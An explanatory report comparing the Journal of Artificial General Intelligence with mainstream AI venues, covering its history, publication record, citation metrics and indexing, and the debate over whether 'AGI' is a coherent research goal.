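# The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence: its standing and influence compared with mainstream AI venues

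## The journal, the venues it is compared with, and how standing is measured

The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence (JAGI) is a peer-reviewed journal, free to read online, for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can work across many domains rather than on one kind of task, though researchers dispute the exact definition. The journal published its first issue in December 2009, well before companies such as OpenAI made the term familiar to the public. Its editor-in-chief is Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University. The Artificial General Intelligence Society, a non-profit organisation registered in Delaware, owns the journal.

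### Origins, owner and publishers

JAGI opened for submissions on 30 September 2008. It charged no fees and let authors choose between traditional and open peer review, according to a blog that tracked new open-access journals (Suber, 2008). Its founders had already met at a 2006 workshop of about 40 researchers and started a yearly conference in 2008. They set up their own outlets because their outlook was not common in mainstream AI, according to Wang's online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026).

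The first issue ran to 61 pages. dblp's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 1* lists a two-page editorial by Wang and three research papers. Marcus Hutter wrote on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. Wang compared ways of formalising evidence, and Bill Hibbard examined bias in formal measures of intelligence. Wang, the editor, therefore wrote two of the four items, which is not unusual for a new journal but gives an idea of how small the circle of contributors was.

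The journal predates the AGI Society, which owns it. According to AGI Society's *Governance*, the Society formed its first board in September 2011, shortly after it was created. Ben Goertzel, who had co-edited the 2006 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, became chair, Wang became vice chair, and Hutter joined the board. Much of that group was still in place in September 2026, when AGI Society's *Leadership & Board* listed Goertzel as chair and Wang as vice chair and journal editor. Wang has therefore edited JAGI since it began, which gives it unusual continuity and probably also makes its standards hard to separate from his judgement.

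The publishing arrangements have changed more often, so the journal is listed under several publishers' names. ScienceGate, a site that aggregates publication data, lists the publisher as De Gruyter Open in its entry *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. That business grew out of Versita, an open-access publisher that De Gruyter bought in 2012. De Gruyter later relaunched its publishing services as Sciendo, as Knowledgespeak's *De Gruyter expands publishing service offering, launches new division* reported. Sciendo was renamed Paradigm on 1 October 2025, according to *Transition from Sciendo to Paradigm* (2025), a notice from another journal on the same platform. JAGI's website now lists the AGI Society as publisher, in partnership with Paradigm. It is less clear when JAGI first moved to one of these companies. The platform dates its copy of the founding editorial, Wang's *What Makes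 JAGI Special* (2009), to 23 November 2011, which would fit a move in the months after the Society was formed. As late as 2012, however, IIIM, a research institute in Iceland, was sending prospective authors to a separate site called Mindmakers for instructions.

JAGI plans two issues a year but has not kept to that schedule. It published one issue in 2009, two in 2010, none in 2011 and three in 2012, according to the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence archive. It published a volume every year from 2012 to 2023, but none is dated 2024. *Volume 15 (2025)* appeared in November 2025, and the first issue of *Volume 16 (2026)* followed in May 2026. Several early issues had guest editors and a theme, such as cognitive architectures (designs for a whole mind rather than a single skill), programs that write their own code, or brain emulation.

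### What the journal asks of a paper

According to its published aims, the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence judges papers more by their long-term bearing on general intelligence than by their immediate applications. It welcomes an article on one component of an AGI system if the author explains how that component relates to intelligence as a whole by discussing "the generality, extensibility, and scalability of the techniques". A paper reporting that a new algorithm scores better on a planning benchmark, for example, would also need to address whether the method could work outside the problems its author tried, whether other faculties could build on it, and whether it would still run on large problems.

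The journal's aims also leave the choice of method open. They cover symbolic, connectionist (neural-network), statistical, evolutionary, robotic, information-theoretic and hybrid work, and they encourage novelty on the ground that the field is at an early stage. As a result, two papers in the same issue may share no technique, test or definition of success, so reviewers have little basis for comparing them and later authors have less reason to cite both.

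### The mainstream venues

Four venues serve here as the mainstream: two journals and two conferences.

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) was founded in 1993 as one of the first scientific journals on the Web. It covers all areas of AI, and the non-profit AI Access Foundation distributes its articles free of charge. Authors pay no fees, according to the journal's entry in Sherpa's database of publishers' policies. JAIR describes itself as a "budgetless" enterprise that runs on donated labour, though it received a small early grant for legal costs from the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. It is the most useful comparison for JAGI because both journals are free to read and were started by researchers rather than a commercial publisher. Since JAIR also began with almost no money, free access and a small budget cannot fully explain any difference in their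 standing.

*Artificial Intelligence*, usually called AIJ, has been published since 1970 and belongs to the commercial publisher Elsevier's list. It takes papers on all aspects of AI, including regular articles, research notes, field reviews and position papers. Elsevier also supports the editorial board's work and, under the same arrangement, the board has substantial funds to promote AI research, according to IJCAI, the body behind one of the field's oldest conferences. An older, undated statement of AIJ's aims differs from JAGI's mainly in how much an author must already have shown to work. It required proposals for new ways of looking at AI problems to include "demonstrations of effectiveness", whereas JAGI accepts an argument about potential. The journals' subject matter overlaps considerably, since the same AIJ statement welcomed architectures that integrate several technologies, as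 many AGI projects do.

The conferences are NeurIPS and ICML. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, first met in 1987 and brought together people who studied neural networks in brains and in machines. It is now the largest meeting in machine learning, the part of AI in which programs improve from data. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, began as a workshop in 1980. It usually meets in the summer, and NeurIPS meets near the end of the year. Each now accepts thousands of papers a year and puts them online for free. Much of the research behind today's leading AI systems first appeared at these two conferences and a few like them, or in preprints also submitted there.

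### Why computer scientists prize conferences

In computer science, unlike most sciences, a conference paper is a finished publication that others cite directly, rather than a preview of a journal article. Authors submit a complete paper by a fixed deadline, several reviewers assess it, the authors can reply, and a decision comes within a few months. Accepted papers appear in the conference proceedings. A journal may take a year or more over repeated rounds of revision, and in machine learning a result can be out of date by then. Conferences also benefit from habit. Hiring and promotion committees in the field recognize the prestige of a NeurIPS or ICML paper, so ambitious students aim for one, which keeps the conferences competitive. Authors often turn to a journal afterwards to publish a longer version with full proofs or a survey.

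Journals have tried to narrow the gap. JAIR states that it usually reviews a paper in about three months, and it publishes accepted articles as soon as it has the final version. JAGI also planned a fast schedule for its special issue on self-programming. According to the call for papers, which IIIM published, submissions were due at the end of July 2012, decisions by the end of September and publication in December.

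Machine learning research appears mainly at conferences, so comparing JAGI with the journals JAIR and AIJ covers only part of the question. The AGI community's closest counterpart to NeurIPS is its own yearly conference, whose proceedings Springer publishes. Some of the community's influence, whatever its size, will have come through those proceedings and will not be included in any figure for the journal.

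### Impact factor, h-index and acceptance rate

The best-known measure of a journal is the impact factor, which the company Clarivate calculates each year. For 2025 the formula is:

impact factor (2025) = citations received in 2025 by items published in 2023 and 2024 ÷ number of citable items published in 2023 and 2024

"Citable items" are research articles and reviews; editorials and letters do not count in the denominator. The impact factor is an average, so it is unstable for a small journal. If a journal published eight papers in two years and they drew sixteen citations in the third, its impact factor would be 2. A ninth paper with forty citations would raise it to 56 ÷ 9, or about 6.2. Because JAGI has no volume for 2024, any impact factor for 2025 would rest on its 2023 papers alone. The two-year window also favours fields that move quickly. The second part of Hutter's paper from JAGI's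 first issue appeared in June 2021, almost twelve years after the first part, and research at that pace will collect many of its citations after the window has closed. NeurIPS and ICML have no impact factor because Clarivate calculates the figure only for journals.

The h-index measures something closer to an accumulated body of work. A journal's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each. If ten papers have 50, 20, 9, 6, 5, 5, 2, 1, 0 and 0 citations, the h-index is 5, because six papers have at least five citations but only four have at least six. It would still be 5 if the top paper had 5,000 citations. This resistance to a single highly cited paper is usually useful, but here it may be a drawback, because a journal could plausibly matter to the history of an idea through one widely read article. The h-index also can't exceed the number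 of papers a journal has published and never falls over time, so a venue with thousands of papers has a large advantage over one that publishes a handful a year. Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic work, publishes a variant called the h5-index, which counts only papers from the last five complete years. It covers both conferences and journals, so it allows comparisons between them, but it excludes venues with fewer than 100 articles in those five years, a threshold well above JAGI's output.

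An acceptance rate is the share of submissions that a venue publishes, and people often treat a low rate as a sign of quality. At large conferences, a low rate partly reflects competition for places, but it also depends on who submits. A well-known conference attracts weak papers along with strong ones, and authors resubmit rejected papers the next season, which lowers the rate further. A specialised journal may receive few papers, most of them from people who know what its editor wants. Venues usually supply their own figures and don't all count the same way. Some leave out papers that an editor rejected without review.

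### Databases and expert rankings

A journal's citation figures depend on the database that supplies them. The main databases add journals in different ways, so a journal may appear in one and not in another.

| Database | Who runs it | How a journal gets in | Citation counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Clarivate | Staff editors select journals against quality criteria; its most prestigious indexes add a test of citation impact | Yes; the source of impact factors |
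| Scopus | Elsevier | A board of outside experts reviews applications | Yes |
| Crossref | A non-profit association of publishers | Publishers register their own articles to obtain permanent identifiers | Yes, from the reference lists that publishers supply |
| OpenAlex | The non-profit OurResearch | Software gathers records from Crossref and many other sources | Yes |
| DBLP | Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre | Staff add computer science venues, with breadth as the aim | None of its own |

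Web of Science and Scopus admit a journal only after someone has judged it sound. A journal missing from them may have failed the review or never applied, and irregular publication can count against an applicant whatever the quality of its papers. A record in Crossref or OpenAlex shows little more than that an article exists and has an identifier. DBLP lists JAGI from its first issue, so computer scientists can find the journal in their standard bibliography, but the listing doesn't show how good they think it is.

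The same paper can have quite different citation counts in different databases. Broad databases include citations from theses, preprints and obscure proceedings that Scopus leaves out, so h-indexes from different sources cannot be fairly compared, and a figure means very little without its date and database. These counts also do not distinguish citations by colleagues at AGI conferences from citations by unconnected researchers at large laboratories. Judging whether work has had influence outside its own community requires looking at who cites it.

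Expert rankings are meant to measure reputation directly. The best known in computer science comes from CORE, an association of university computing departments in Australia and New Zealand, whose panels grade venues from A* down to C. CORE stopped ranking journals in February 2022 to concentrate on conferences, according to the notice on its entry for the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and the journal list was last updated in 2020. Any CORE grade for a journal therefore predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the surge of interest in AGI that followed. CORE's decision is also slight evidence that computer scientists think reputations are made mainly at conferences.

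These measures all concern standing, meaning how researchers rate and use a venue. Influence on ideas is harder to trace. A definition can pass from a journal into conference talks, popular books and company documents without being cited, and a journal with few readers can still have brought together a group whose vocabulary others later adopted. That vocabulary may also have spread by other routes, with little help from the journal. The questions about JAGI are therefore whether it is as marginal as its size and irregular schedule suggest, and whether marginal standing has also meant little influence.

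## The dispute over the AGI label and a separate journal

Arguments about AGI often conflate whether general intelligence is a sound research goal with whether JAGI is a good journal. A researcher could share the goal and still send every paper to NeurIPS. Almost all of the published criticism concerns the goal and the AGI label.

### The case against the label

The most common complaint is that "AGI" has no settled meaning. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, reported that AI researchers hotly debate what the term means, "or whether it means anything coherent at all". She added that large companies and governments were already making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would bring. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, calls the concept a convenient fiction, according to NYU's *AGI's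 ETA*.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues made the fullest version of this complaint in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which ICML published in 2025. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse: people who share a word assume that they share a goal; vague concepts aggravate bad science; researchers present value judgements as technical ones; luck or money can commit the field to a goal with little merit; appeals to generality postpone decisions about what a system is for; and the people and disciplines affected get little say.

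The charge of bad science is the most relevant to a journal. If researchers do not say what would count as general intelligence, nobody can tell which results would count against their claim. They can run an open-ended experiment, notice something interesting and present it as confirmation of a hypothesis they never stated in advance. "Generality" has the same problem, since two research groups using different senses of the word could each truthfully say that their system was the more general. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight senses in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, how it copes with data it has not seen, and whether it has a general internal representation.

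An older mainstream view holds that AI advances by working on problems with agreed tests. In the 2010 edition of their widely used textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote that AI had adopted the scientific method, with researchers now building on existing theories and basing their claims on "rigorous theorems or hard experimental evidence rather than on intuition". Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson quote this passage in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* to describe a change they regret. Russell and Norvig were describing progress in the field, though, and were not opposing the goal of AGI. Norvig co-wrote a 2023 essay called *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*.

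In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which they can hardly do for an algorithm advertised as able to learn and act in any environment. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take up this argument. It applies to the AGI community as well as the companies, because Marcus Hutter, who wrote in JAGI's first issue, studies universal agents of that kind. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite Shane Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence" as a definition that leaves its values unexamined.

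The doubters do not all recommend the same solution. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are nearly as critical of the race for top benchmark scores, since a system can score well because test questions leaked into its training data. They are wary even of ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed to measure general ability, because media attention has turned it into another contest. They want many specific goals, with evidence that a system meets its users' needs. Their position differs considerably from the textbook's confidence in experiments and theorems.

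The objection to hype has a long history. AI went through several "winters", when funding dried up after researchers had promised too much. Other computer scientists came to view the field with suspicion, and many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" altogether, according to a report on the future of AI research from one of the field's main scientific societies, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). The AI community learned not to speculate about the future. Putting "general intelligence" in a journal's title in 2009 broke that habit, so some of the journal's cool reception probably had little to do with the quality of its papers.

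### How many researchers share the doubts

AAAI's report gives the best available numbers on mainstream opinion. Francesca Rossi, then the society's president, chose 24 experienced researchers, who worked on 17 topics, including AGI, from summer 2024 to spring 2025. AAAI also surveyed its community and received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied systems, so the percentages on AGI probably come from well under 475 people.

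TechSpot reported that 77% of the surveyed researchers put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which 23% preferred. AGI is therefore not the mainstream's first priority, but this does not necessarily mean that the 77% think the idea incoherent, because a researcher who believes in AGI could still put safety first. In the same survey, 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms exist, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. People who thought the research empty might also oppose a halt, but the figure fits better with researchers regarding AGI as a legitimate subject and a poor goal for organising the field.

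Two other results are somewhat favorable to the AGI community. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. And 61.8% of those who answered the question estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. JAGI published symbolic and hybrid work throughout the years when neural networks dominated the large conferences. These opinions date from early 2025 at the latest, and AI has advanced quickly since, so they show what researchers believed then but are only weak evidence of which methods will work.

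In *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025), the report's chapter chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, 79% of respondents disagreed that public perception of AI matches reality, and 90% agreed that the mismatch was hindering research. Most of the 90% said that hype was driving the direction of research. But only 36% of the survey's respondents, about 170 people, answered these questions, and the chapter warns of self-selection. Respondents were also asked "in what way" the mismatch was hindering research, which presupposes that it was. The questions concerned hype about AI in general, so the answers only indirectly support the case against the word "AGI".

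### The original goal of AI

Defenders of the label reply that AGI is AI's original goal under a new name. Wang argues that AI began as an attempt to build thinking machines, but several ambitious projects failed, and in the 1970s and 1980s the mainstream turned to problems in single domains, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. On this account, the field became a set of loosely related subfields with no common foundation, and the "G" was needed only because narrower work had taken over the name "AI". Wang gave much the same account in a talk in Shanghai in June 2007, two years before the journal appeared.

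The historical premise is largely right. Brooks recounts that John McCarthy's proposal for the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name covered computers that use language, form concepts and abstractions, improve themselves and think creatively. But the proposal also listed these as separate topics, and its authors wrote individual plans of work. The division of labour that Wang regrets therefore existed from the start, even if the people who began it expected the parts to be combined.

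In a later paper, Wang and colleagues give a reason why separately studied parts of intelligence may not combine into a whole. They argue that mainstream AI inherited a method from computer science: specify a problem as a function from inputs to outputs, find an algorithm that computes it, and run the algorithm on a machine. This method always treats the same input the same way, whereas how people solve a problem depends on their experience and the situation. In their view, an intelligent system links many small steps together as it goes, and the whole process never exactly repeats. Adaptivity, creativity and robustness would then be features of one system, and studying them separately would make the task harder.

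If this is correct, it also supports using different reviewers, because those who ask for a fixed problem, an algorithm and a measured score are asking for the wrong thing. But a process that never repeats is difficult to test, so the more a researcher relies on this argument, the easier it is to criticize the work as vague. Large language models also pose a problem for the argument, because fixed training algorithms produced them, and Wang himself writes that they show "astonishing capability in many domains". He can fairly answer that capability in many domains is only one meaning of general intelligence, and that continual learning from experience is another.

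### Objections and replies

In the introduction to *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the proceedings of the 2006 workshop, Wang and Ben Goertzel set out to refute the standard objections to AGI. Wang lists eight: that AGI is impossible, dangerous or premature; that research on it is fruitless or mere hype; that general intelligence does not exist; that specialised systems outperform general ones; and that existing AI already covers the subject. Four of these are most relevant to a journal devoted to AGI.

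Some critics still claim that general intelligence does not exist. The Harvard cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, in remarks carried by Slashdot, said that there is "no such thing as an automatic, omniscient, omnipotent solver of every problem". Wang and Goertzel had already disowned that idea in 2007, when they described AGI as a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". This answers Pinker, since a system with the potential to learn need not be omniscient. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about vagueness, because any failure can be blamed on a lack of "proper experience". Bowen Xu (2024), in *Response to "Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence"*, defends a more modest position. He concedes to Mitchell that the field still lacks a clear and serious definition, but says that "general" has always meant not tied to a domain,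 in opposition to the mainstream of the time. That meaning is enough to identify a research tradition, but not to tell whether a given system has succeeded.

The objection that special-purpose systems do better was strong in 2006, and it often still is for a single well-defined problem. The Decoder noted that AAAI's panel pointed to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, as a specialised system that has sped up science. Wang answers that such solutions lack generality and flexibility, so success at one task is little evidence of intelligence. The general use of chatbots that handle many kinds of task supports his reply, and he includes ChatGPT among his representative AGI projects. But mainstream neural networks made these chatbots possible, so AGI's defenders have a stronger claim to have been right about pursuing general intelligence than about how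 to achieve it.

As for hype, Goertzel's preface to *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* offered the papers as evidence that AGI was "a fit and proper subject for serious science and engineering exploration". He wrote that an "AGI Winter" was thawing and was confident that another volume in two or three years would show the field "yet further dramatically advanced". Eight of the 13 representative projects that Wang named in 2007 are also among the 13 in his 2026 list, including Soar and ACT-R, two long-running designs for a whole mind. Their survival suggests that they are serious research programmes, but also that none of them achieved the breakthrough Goertzel expected. The only newcomer on the list that the general public would recognise is ChatGPT. On present-day hype, the two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Wang dismisses announcements that AGI has arrived as personal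 opinions, and warns that people often credit a system with a general ability after seeing one instance of it.

The question of whether current AI already includes AGI matters most for the journal, since a subject that existing venues cover does not need a new one. Mainstream conferences in the 2000s hosted some discussion of the subject. Wang's *Artificial Intelligence: What It Is, and What It Should Be*, presented at an AAAI symposium in 2006, argued that the field was working on the wrong thing. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, recalls in *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?* that he helped to organise a NeurIPS workshop on human-level AI in the same period, when the topic was controversial. But symposia and workshops are side events, and they do little for a career compared with a paper in the main programme. The case for a separate journal was therefore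 reasonably strong when this one began.

The case for a separate journal is weaker now that mainstream venues discuss AGI. ICML has published a critique of AGI as a goal. *The AI Race* (2025), a paper listed under AAAI's 2025 conference, argues that current neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. AAAI made AGI the subject of the first video discussion of its report, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), and IJCAI held a panel in August 2025 titled *How far are we away from Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025). Researchers can debate AGI in many venues, but someone with an unfinished design for a whole mind and no benchmark results may still find few besides JAGI and the AGI conference.

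### A journal run by believers

The critics supply one of the better arguments for a separate venue. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the decades in which AI neglected neural networks, partly because gatekeepers disfavoured unpopular lines of research, and they recommend that the field support many approaches at once. NeurIPS started out serving neural-network researchers when other methods dominated AI. A separate venue can sustain work on an unfashionable idea until it produces results that outsiders cannot ignore, though it can also sustain work on a bad idea.

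The corresponding worry is that believers in AGI will review one another too gently. The proceedings of the 2006 workshop give some grounds for it. They include a comparison of four AGI designs in which the designers answered questions about their own systems, and the editors printed the answers unaltered. Two of the four designers, Goertzel and Wang, also edited the book. This was an informal exchange in a workshop volume, so it is weak evidence of how JAGI treats submissions. The journal's own page lists an undated rejection rate of "more than 30%", so it could accept as many as two papers in three or very few. A low rejection rate could result from lenient reviewing or from a small, self-selected pool of authors.

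There appears to be little or no published criticism of JAGI itself. Mitchell, Togelius, Pinker and the AAAI panel object to a concept, a prediction or hype, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not discuss the journal. The suspicion that its reviewing is lenient is therefore an inference from who runs JAGI, and nobody seems to have tested it by examining the papers or the referees' reports. The lack of criticism is also weak evidence of the journal's quality, since critics rarely write about a journal they do not read.

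## What the citation and indexing record shows

JAGI publishes far fewer papers than JAIR or AIJ, and fewer of its papers are heavily cited. The exact gap is hard to state because no single database has full figures for all three journals.

### JAGI beside JAIR and AIJ

ScienceGate counts 58 JAGI documents and gives the journal an h-index of 9, but its newest JAGI article dates from 2021. It also counts only four JAGI documents in the past five years, though it lists ten from 2019 to 2021. The site has probably stopped adding new issues of the journal while its five-year window has kept moving forward.

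Better figures exist for the other two journals. Journal Metrics, a website that calculates scores from OpenAlex data, profiles them in *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both use data from August 2026, so they allow the fairest comparison in the table below. JAIR's total citations come from Rankless, another site built on OpenAlex, and AIJ's come from Exaly, which ranks journals by citations. AIJ's impact factor comes from Wikiwand's copy of the Wikipedia article *Artificial Intelligence (journal)*.

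| Measure | JAGI | JAIR | AIJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items published | 58 (ScienceGate, records end in 2021) | 1,850 (Journal Metrics, August 2026) | 4,829 (Journal Metrics, August 2026) |
| Total citations | Not established | About 84,900 (Rankless, undated) | 297,118 (Exaly, May 2024) |
| h-index | 9 (ScienceGate, records end in 2021) | 154 (Journal Metrics, August 2026) | 299 (Journal Metrics, August 2026) |
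| Two-year citation average from OpenAlex | Not established | 4.1 (Journal Metrics, August 2026) | 3.4 (Journal Metrics, August 2026) |
| Clarivate impact factor | Not established | Not confirmed | 4.6 for 2024 (Wikiwand) |
| Selective indexing | Not established | Science Citation Index, INSPEC, MathSciNet | Science Citation Index Expanded, Scopus |

The 2024 impact factor of 4 for JAIR is unconfirmed. If it is correct, JAIR ranks slightly below AIJ on Clarivate's measure, whereas OpenAlex puts JAIR ahead. Part of the reason may be that OpenAlex counts covers, contents pages and similar material, which it calls paratext, as works. This material is rarely cited, and it made up 9.2% of AIJ's output in OpenAlex from 2021 to 2024. Because the order of two established journals can depend on the measure used, a difference of about a point between venues means very little.

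AIJ's rank among its peers also depends on the measure. Elsevier's CiteScore is similar to the impact factor but covers four years. AIJ's CiteScore for 2024 was 15, according to TU Dresden's research database. LetPub, a website for authors choosing a journal, lists a CiteScore of 11.9, probably for a later year. That score puts AIJ 69th of 570 AI journals, roughly the top eighth, but Journal Metrics places it only in the second quartile of its AI category.

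Some of the sources also contain plain errors. Rankless lists JAIR as active since 1950, 43 years before its founding, and counts about 1,300 papers, while Journal Metrics counts 1,850 works using the same database. Exaly's list credits JAIR with six articles and 104 citations, which must be a fragment of the journal's record. JAGI is absent from the list, which has more than 330 titles, including some with a single article. But the list is also missing nearly all of JAIR's articles, so it is poor evidence about a much smaller journal. ScienceGate could have similar faults, so JAGI's h-index of 9 is best treated as approximate.

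### Articles per year

Counting articles on the issue pages gives a firmer idea of JAGI's size. The figures for 2021 to 2025 come from researchr, an online bibliography, and exclude one duplicate entry. The 2020 figure comes from dblp's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 11*. The other two columns come from Journal Metrics.

| Year | JAGI | JAIR | AIJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | At least 2 | 76 | 111 |
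| 2020 | 4 | 81 | 107 |
| 2021 | 4 | 100 | 123 |
| 2022 | 1 | 119 | 116 |
| 2023 | 2 | 98 | 140 |
| 2024 | 0 | 105 | 132 |
| 2025 | 2 | 131 | 110 |

From 2021 to 2025, JAGI published nine items, compared with 553 in JAIR and 621 in AIJ. JAGI's own list of volumes also shows a gap in 2024.

The two items of 2025 make up a special issue on cognitive architectures. One is a two-page editorial, *Special Issue on the Exploration of Cognitive Architectures* (2025), by Christian Lebiere of Carnegie Mellon University, who also co-edited a JAGI issue on the subject in 2010. The other is Paul Rosenbloom's *In Search of Insight* (2025), a 59-page memoir of nearly half a century spent designing architectures such as Soar and Sigma. Lebiere calls the memoir "an unusual mix of biographical, technical and scientific content". JAGI therefore published no conventional research article in 2024 or 2025. It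 accepted the editorial the day after Lebiere submitted it on 20 November, but this isn't evidence of how JAGI reviews research, since journals don't normally send editorials to referees. Another issue followed in May 2026, but it is unclear how many articles it contains.

JAGI was busier in its early years. dblp's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 3* lists at least six items for 2012. Of the years with a known count, 2013 had the most, with 12 articles: two in each of the first two issues and eight in the third, on brain emulation. Output then fell to two in *Volume 5 (2014)* and recovered to seven in *Volume 6 (2015)*. Counts for 2010 and for 2016 to 2018 are missing, but the known years up to 2021 add up to at least 41 items. ScienceGate's total of 58 looks about right, since it leaves a plausible 17 for the missing years and the rest of 2019. Adding the five later items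 gives roughly 63 by the end of 2025.

These yearly counts use the date on the volume, which can differ from the publication date. The 2013 articles are dated April 2014 online, and the second issue of 2019, labelled January, contains an article from August. A database using online dates could show no articles for 2013 and 14 for 2014. In a large journal these differences average out, but in one this small they could move most of two years' output into or out of the period used to calculate an impact factor.

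The window is also a problem because JAGI published nothing in 2024 and only one citable item in 2025. The journal's impact factor for 2026 would therefore be the number of citations that year to Rosenbloom's memoir and its editorial.

### Which databases include JAGI

Selective databases cover both mainstream journals, AIJ and JAIR. LetPub lists AIJ in the Science Citation Index Expanded, one of the more demanding Web of Science indexes, and TU Dresden gives Scopus ratings for it. A page on an Iraqi university's website lists JAIR in the Science Citation Index, as well as in INSPEC and MathSciNet, which cover engineering and mathematics.

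A web search found no entry for JAGI in Web of Science, Scopus or the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), which vets open-access journals against basic standards, but only the databases' own title lists would show for certain whether they index it. JAGI's own page lists no indexing service or impact factor. Journals usually advertise both when they have them, so JAGI is probably missing from at least the more prestigious indexes, though the evidence for this is weak.

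The same uncertainty applies to the Nordic registers, which sort journals into levels. Norway's register gives approved academic channels level 1 or 2 and unapproved ones level 0, according to its *Levels and changes in levels*. No entry for JAGI has been found there either. If JAGI has no entry, that would count less against it than level 0, because it may only mean that nobody has proposed the journal.

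Searching these lists by JAGI's ISSN, 1946-0163, avoids confusion with the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence General science* (JAIGS), a different publication. Someone searching by title or abbreviation could easily mistake that journal's indexing status or scores for JAGI's.

JAGI has a sound archival record. The ISSN Portal, the international register of periodicals, has a confirmed entry for it, last updated in November 2024. Three archives, including the Library of Congress, together hold every issue from 2009 to 2023 except the first of 2019. JAGI's papers should therefore survive if the journal closes, but this is not evidence of their quality, because archives preserve journals without grading them.

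### NeurIPS and ICML

The conferences are much larger. NeurIPS received about 21,600 submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted about 5,300, or roughly a quarter. It accepted more than 80 times as many papers that year as JAGI had published since 2009. ICML received about 12,100 submissions in 2025 and accepted around 27%. In Google Scholar's 2025 rankings, which cover papers from 2020 to 2024, NeurIPS had an h5-index above 300 and ICML had one above 250, while JAGI is too small to have one.

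Rejection rates are little help in comparing JAGI with mainstream venues either. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions, while JAGI reports only that it rejects at least 30%. In a year like 2022, when JAGI published one article, one rejection would have made the rate 50%, and four would have made it 80%.

### One heavily cited article

Average citation counts are a poor guide to JAGI, largely because of Wang's 2019 article on how to define AI. Crossref counted 531 citations to it in May 2026. Spread over the 58 documents in ScienceGate's count, those citations alone would give JAGI a mean of about 9.2 per paper, even if nobody had cited the other 57. With 63 items, the mean would be about 8.4. The 9.2 figure illustrates the effect and is not JAGI's true average at any date, because the citation and document counts come from different sources about five years apart.

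The same article can raise the h-index by at most one, because it adds no more than one paper to the number above any citation threshold. If the other 57 papers alone have an h-index of 8, the full set has an h-index of 8 or 9, whether the extra paper has nine citations or 531.

An h-index of 9 means that at most nine papers had ten or more citations, so at least 49 of the 58 documents had nine or fewer in ScienceGate's count. Those 49 had at most 441 citations in total, fewer than Wang's article alone had by 2026.

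The article would have moved an impact factor more sharply. The 2021 figure would have included it, because the window covered 2019 and 2020, but the 2022 figure would have excluded it. JAGI's score could have risen steeply and then dropped just as steeply while its editor, reviewers and standards stayed the same.

Larger journals have skewed citations too. JAIR's two-year average is higher than AIJ's, but its typical paper does worse. Journal Metrics compares each paper with the world average for its field, year and type, which it sets at 1.0. The median paper from 2021 to 2024 scored 0.86 at JAIR and 1.10 at AIJ. JAIR's average is higher because 4.7% of its papers ranked in the top 1% worldwide, compared with 2.9% of AIJ's. With more than 400 papers in the sample, though, JAIR's average does not depend on any one of them.

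### How marginal is the journal?

The strongest evidence that JAGI is marginal is how little it publishes. A journal with nine items in five years cannot be a field's main venue, and correcting for skewed citation averages does not change that. Researchers looking for current work on general intelligence would have found very little in JAGI since 2021. Its uncertain indexing also gives authors reason to publish elsewhere, because universities often use indexing databases to decide which publications count towards a job or a grant.

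The low citation counts for most of the journal's papers also support the case. At least 49 of the 58 documents had nine citations or fewer, and this finding avoids the fair objection that a mean is nearly useless for so few documents. ScienceGate may have missed citations, though, and eight of the documents dated from 2020 or 2021 and had had little time to collect any. Some of the 58 are also editorials, which few people cite. Even so, the undercount would have to be large for most of these to be widely read papers.

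The reply works much better against the comparison of h-indexes. JAGI's h-index cannot exceed 58, its number of papers, so setting its 9 beside 154 and 299 greatly exaggerates the difference in quality. A fairer comparison is with 58 papers from a mainstream journal. About one JAIR paper in 12 has at least 154 citations, so a random 58 would include about five of them. JAGI has at least one, Wang's, and an h-index of 9 leaves room for several more. JAIR has also had 16 more years to collect citations. JAGI's best papers may therefore not be as far behind as the raw figures suggest.

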